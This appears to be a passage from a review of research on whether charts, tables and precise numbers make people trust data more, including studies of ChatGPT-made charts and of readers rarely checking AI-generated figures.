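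In a second experiment, 56 students gave average ratings of 4.66 without a chart and 5.75 with one. It made no difference whether the chart's axis started at 0% or 50%. Both groups reported the size of the reduction about equally well, so Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart hadn't raised ratings by improving understanding or memory. The chart's effect was larger among students who agreed more strongly with the statement "I believe in science".

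The third experiment used a chemical formula instead of a chart. Shoppers who saw the formula for an anti-inflammatory drug expected it to work for about six hours, compared with four for those who didn't. Most people can't tell from a formula how long a drug lasts, so this result fits the scientific-look explanation best. However, it came from only 57 people and was only borderline statistically significant. Another reason for caution is that Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data, though this doesn't show that anything is wrong with these experiments.

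Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tested whether the chart might simply help people judge how well the drug works. They ran four replications with 623 participants in total, more than five times as many as in the two original chart experiments. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably only very slightly.

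A chart of two numbers might help readers see the size of a change. The original text described the drop from 87% to 47% as "forty percent", but it is 40 percentage points, or 46%. Someone looking at the bars could see that the drug had cut illness almost in half.

Tal also reports a follow-up with 111 people, in which one version of the chart raised the effectiveness rating from 6.18 to 7.18. The evidence conflicts, but the independent replications are much larger. Dragicevic and Jansen suggest that the effect may appear only under specific conditions. In all the chart experiments, the text already gave the numbers. A chatbot's chart may contain figures that appear nowhere in its text, and the experiments didn't test how much people trust those.

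The style of a chart can affect how credible it seems. Song, Cho and colleagues, in *Visualizing Trust*, showed people bar charts with the same data but different designs. Colour made a chart's message more credible, while hand-drawn lettering and cartoon-style bars made it less credible. Plotting software usually produces coloured bars and standard fonts, so a chatbot's chart tends to have the more credible style whether or not its data are real. These results don't establish that a chart is more credible than no chart, but Song and colleagues cite an earlier study in which news articles seemed more credible with a static chart than without one.

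### Charts, tables and paragraphs

Pandey and colleagues (2014) compared charts with tables. According to Fratamico's class presentation on the study, *The Persuasive Power of Data Visualization* (2014), the researchers asked 720 people in the US how much they agreed with a statement about video games, corporate tax or prison, such as "lowering corporate income tax creates jobs". The participants then saw evidence for the statement in charts or tables and answered the question again.

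Charts changed the minds of people without a strong opinion more than tables did. Fratamico puts the advantage at about 8%. Tables seemed to work better among people who strongly disagreed with the statement at the start. *Data Visualization for Human Rights Advocacy* (Rall, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2016), a later article by members of the same team, is more cautious about the result for tables. That result was statistically significant when the researchers combined all three topics, but for only one topic on its own.

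The study measured opinions about a conclusion, not trust in the numbers. A reader can accept every figure and still reject the argument. For example, one piece of evidence was that video game sales had quadrupled between 1995 and 2008 while juvenile crime fell. Those figures could be correct without showing that violent games are harmless.

A comparison between charts and prose is available only second-hand. *Chaos of data* describes a talk by the journalist John Burn-Murdoch about results from Nyhan and Reifler (2017). According to this account, Republicans were three to four times more likely to accept climate science after seeing a chart than after reading a paragraph of statistics. But the percentages it gives are for denial. After seeing a chart, about 10% of Republicans denied that global warming was happening, compared with 33% to 42% after reading a paragraph. If everyone else accepted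 it, acceptance was about 90% after a chart and 58% to 67% after a paragraph, so it was 1.3 to 1.6 times as common after a chart.

That is still a large difference, and it would support the idea that charts persuade people more than prose does. But the difference may come from clarity rather than trust, since a rising temperature is easier to see in a line chart than in a paragraph. Neither study included AI-generated numbers.

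### Precise numbers

People tend to treat precise numbers as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments by Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014). In the first, volunteers judged how confident other people had been in their answers to geography questions, and an answer such as 20.85 miles seemed more confident than 21 miles. The second measured whether volunteers relied on precise numbers. They played a price-guessing game with suggestions from an audience, and preferred advisers who gave figures such as $63 to those who gave round ones such as $60.

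In both experiments, the precise figures appeared to come from people. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested whether the source matters. They gave 112 people a retail price of $30 or $29.75 for a DVD drive and asked them to estimate how much a retailer had paid for it. Some participants were told it was a major retailer's price. The others chose three retailers, and a computer program appeared to calculate the average price. The table shows how far, on average, their estimates fell below the retail price.

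| Source of the price | $30 | $29.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $8.20 | $4.70 |
| Computer program | $7.60 | $8.10 |

People stayed much closer to the precise price than to the round one when the price came from the retailer, but precision made no clear difference when it came from the program. Zhang and Schwarz explain this by the unwritten rules of conversation. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much detail as is useful and justified, so they treat extra detail as information. They don't expect a program to choose its level of detail for their benefit.

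Precision also had to be relevant to affect readers' guesses. In a second experiment, students read that the basketball player ranked fifth in the league for shooting accuracy had scored on 50% of his shots or, in another version, 50.2%. The more precise figure raised their average guess for the eighth-ranked player from 41.0% to 47.3%, but made no clear difference to their guesses for the player ranked 108th.

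It is unclear what this means for chatbots, because no known study has repeated the 2013 experiment with one. Readers might give no extra weight to a chatbot's decimal places, since a chatbot is a computer program. But a chatbot also answers in conversation, so readers may interpret its choice of words and numbers as they would a person's. The program in the experiment only displayed a message about fetching price data, followed by the result.

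The experiment also changed the type of price along with its source. The retailer gave a single price, while the program gave an average of three, and averages are seldom round numbers. That may be why people ignored the extra digits, and if so, a human who reported an average would have had the same effect. People still took the program's figure into account, since their estimates were about as close to it as to the retailer's round price.

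If readers trust a chatbot's answers more when the numbers are precise, they would tend to trust tables more than prose, even when the tables are no more accurate. A model that is guessing can write "roughly 8" in prose, but in a table column with one decimal place it is expected to give a figure like 8.1.

### Clear charts with hidden flaws

*Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people judge charts from a chatbot. In the study, 20 people with no training or professional experience in data visualisation each used ChatGPT for three tasks with a supplied dataset about films or cars. One task, for example, was to show an investor which film genres tend to perform better. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts.

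Three researchers then judged 22 of the charts unusable and another 20 of limited use. The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each, and the most common were missing units, unsuitable labels and axes that didn't start at zero. ChatGPT didn't identify any of the 42 worst charts as a problem, although it suggested optional improvements to 30 of them.

Participants still rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 and their satisfaction at 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5. In interviews, eight of them linked their trust to how clear the charts looked. One described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand" and reported high trust, although that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws. Seven participants saw ChatGPT's ability to follow their instructions as a reason to trust it.

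Some mistakes were impossible to see in the chart. Two participants made almost identical line charts of film budgets and revenue over time, but the charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other. Both calculations may have been correct, so the charts may not contain any fabricated numbers, but a reader would need to know which calculation ChatGPT had used.

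The study supports the clarity explanation, but it can't show that charts increase trust because it had no group that received the same results in a table or in prose. Such a group might have been just as satisfied. ChatGPT was also working from real data, so the findings are mostly about poor design and interpretation, and a chart of invented data could look just as clear.

Research on text suggests that clarity can also increase trust when there is no chart. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of AI answers and asked which was more trustworthy. Many chose the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or more practical. Elhamdadi and colleagues found that complex designs could reduce trust in charts about Covid-19 and crop disease. Readers might therefore trust an AI-generated table more than a cluttered paragraph, but trust it less if it has too many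 columns to follow.

### Does it look as if someone compiled the data?

No known study has directly tested whether people who see a table assume that somebody collected its contents. The closest evidence is about naming sources. One participant in the study by Elhamdadi and colleagues trusted Covid-19 data because the chart named the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, as its source. Łajewska and Balog found that naming sources raised trust more than the other kinds of explanation they tested, but only for factual or technical questions.

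The effect may be small in practice. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several indicators a chatbot could show next to its answers. Labels giving sources or the model's confidence scored highest for trust, but the differences were fairly small and largely disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Before learning this, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 on average.

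A model can also make a wrong answer look as if it rests on evidence. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested this with 205 people. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an AI answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations in different styles, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7.

Participants said they based their rating on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. People who relied on their own knowledge distinguished wrong answers from correct ones much better, with averages of 4.47 and 5.76. Citations and statistics raised trust more consistently than any other kind of evidence, so including numbers can make a wrong answer more credible.

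This experiment is also the closest known test of format. It compared plain text with "visual emphasis", a category that included figures, highlighting and tables. Trust was similar for the two in all subjects except mathematics and logic, where visual emphasis raised it significantly. The two most persuasive combinations of styles both had citations or statistics and a neutral tone, but one used visual emphasis and the other plain text. They raised trust in wrong answers by 0.91 and 0.86 points.

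The results suggest that evidence matters more than layout, but the test of layout was weak. Fan and colleagues grouped tables with other visual features, so their results can't isolate the effect of a table. Their example of visual emphasis is a sentence that begins "The chart below shows". Llama 3.3 70B writes only text, so some participants may have read about a chart without seeing one. The study also measured only stated trust, not whether anyone would have used a table's figures or looked them up.

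### How often people check

People who say they doubt ChatGPT don't always check its data. Eight of the 20 participants in *Vibe Visualizing* expressed some scepticism about ChatGPT, and one said it could get "pretty big things wrong". Yet Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify data in all 60 sessions. In most of these, participants asked ChatGPT about its own calculations or methods, which isn't an independent check. Participants usually reacted only when a chart looked wrong.

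Participants rated their likelihood of verifying the results at an average of 2.93 out of 5. This is close to the middle of the scale, although Lee and colleagues describe it as low. The small number of actual attempts to verify the results is more informative, but it may also reflect the setting. The investor was imaginary, so a wrong chart would have had no consequences, and participants had little reason to suspect the data because the researchers had supplied it.

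People seem to consider the stakes when deciding whether to check a model's answer. In interviews and written accounts like those in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users can explain when they would check, and a quarter of that study's participants said it depended on the likely consequences of an error. Many skipped checking when they wanted a simple fact or general knowledge. A single statistic can easily look like a simple fact, even when a model has invented it.

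A table might discourage checking because it contains more numbers to check. Someone can look up all three figures in a paragraph, but few people would look up all 56 in the table of seven countries over eight years. If one of the 56 is wrong and a reader checks five at random, the chance of finding the error is about 9%. Otherwise, the reader would find nothing wrong and might trust the rest of the table more. No known study has measured how many cells people check, or what they conclude when the ones they check are right.
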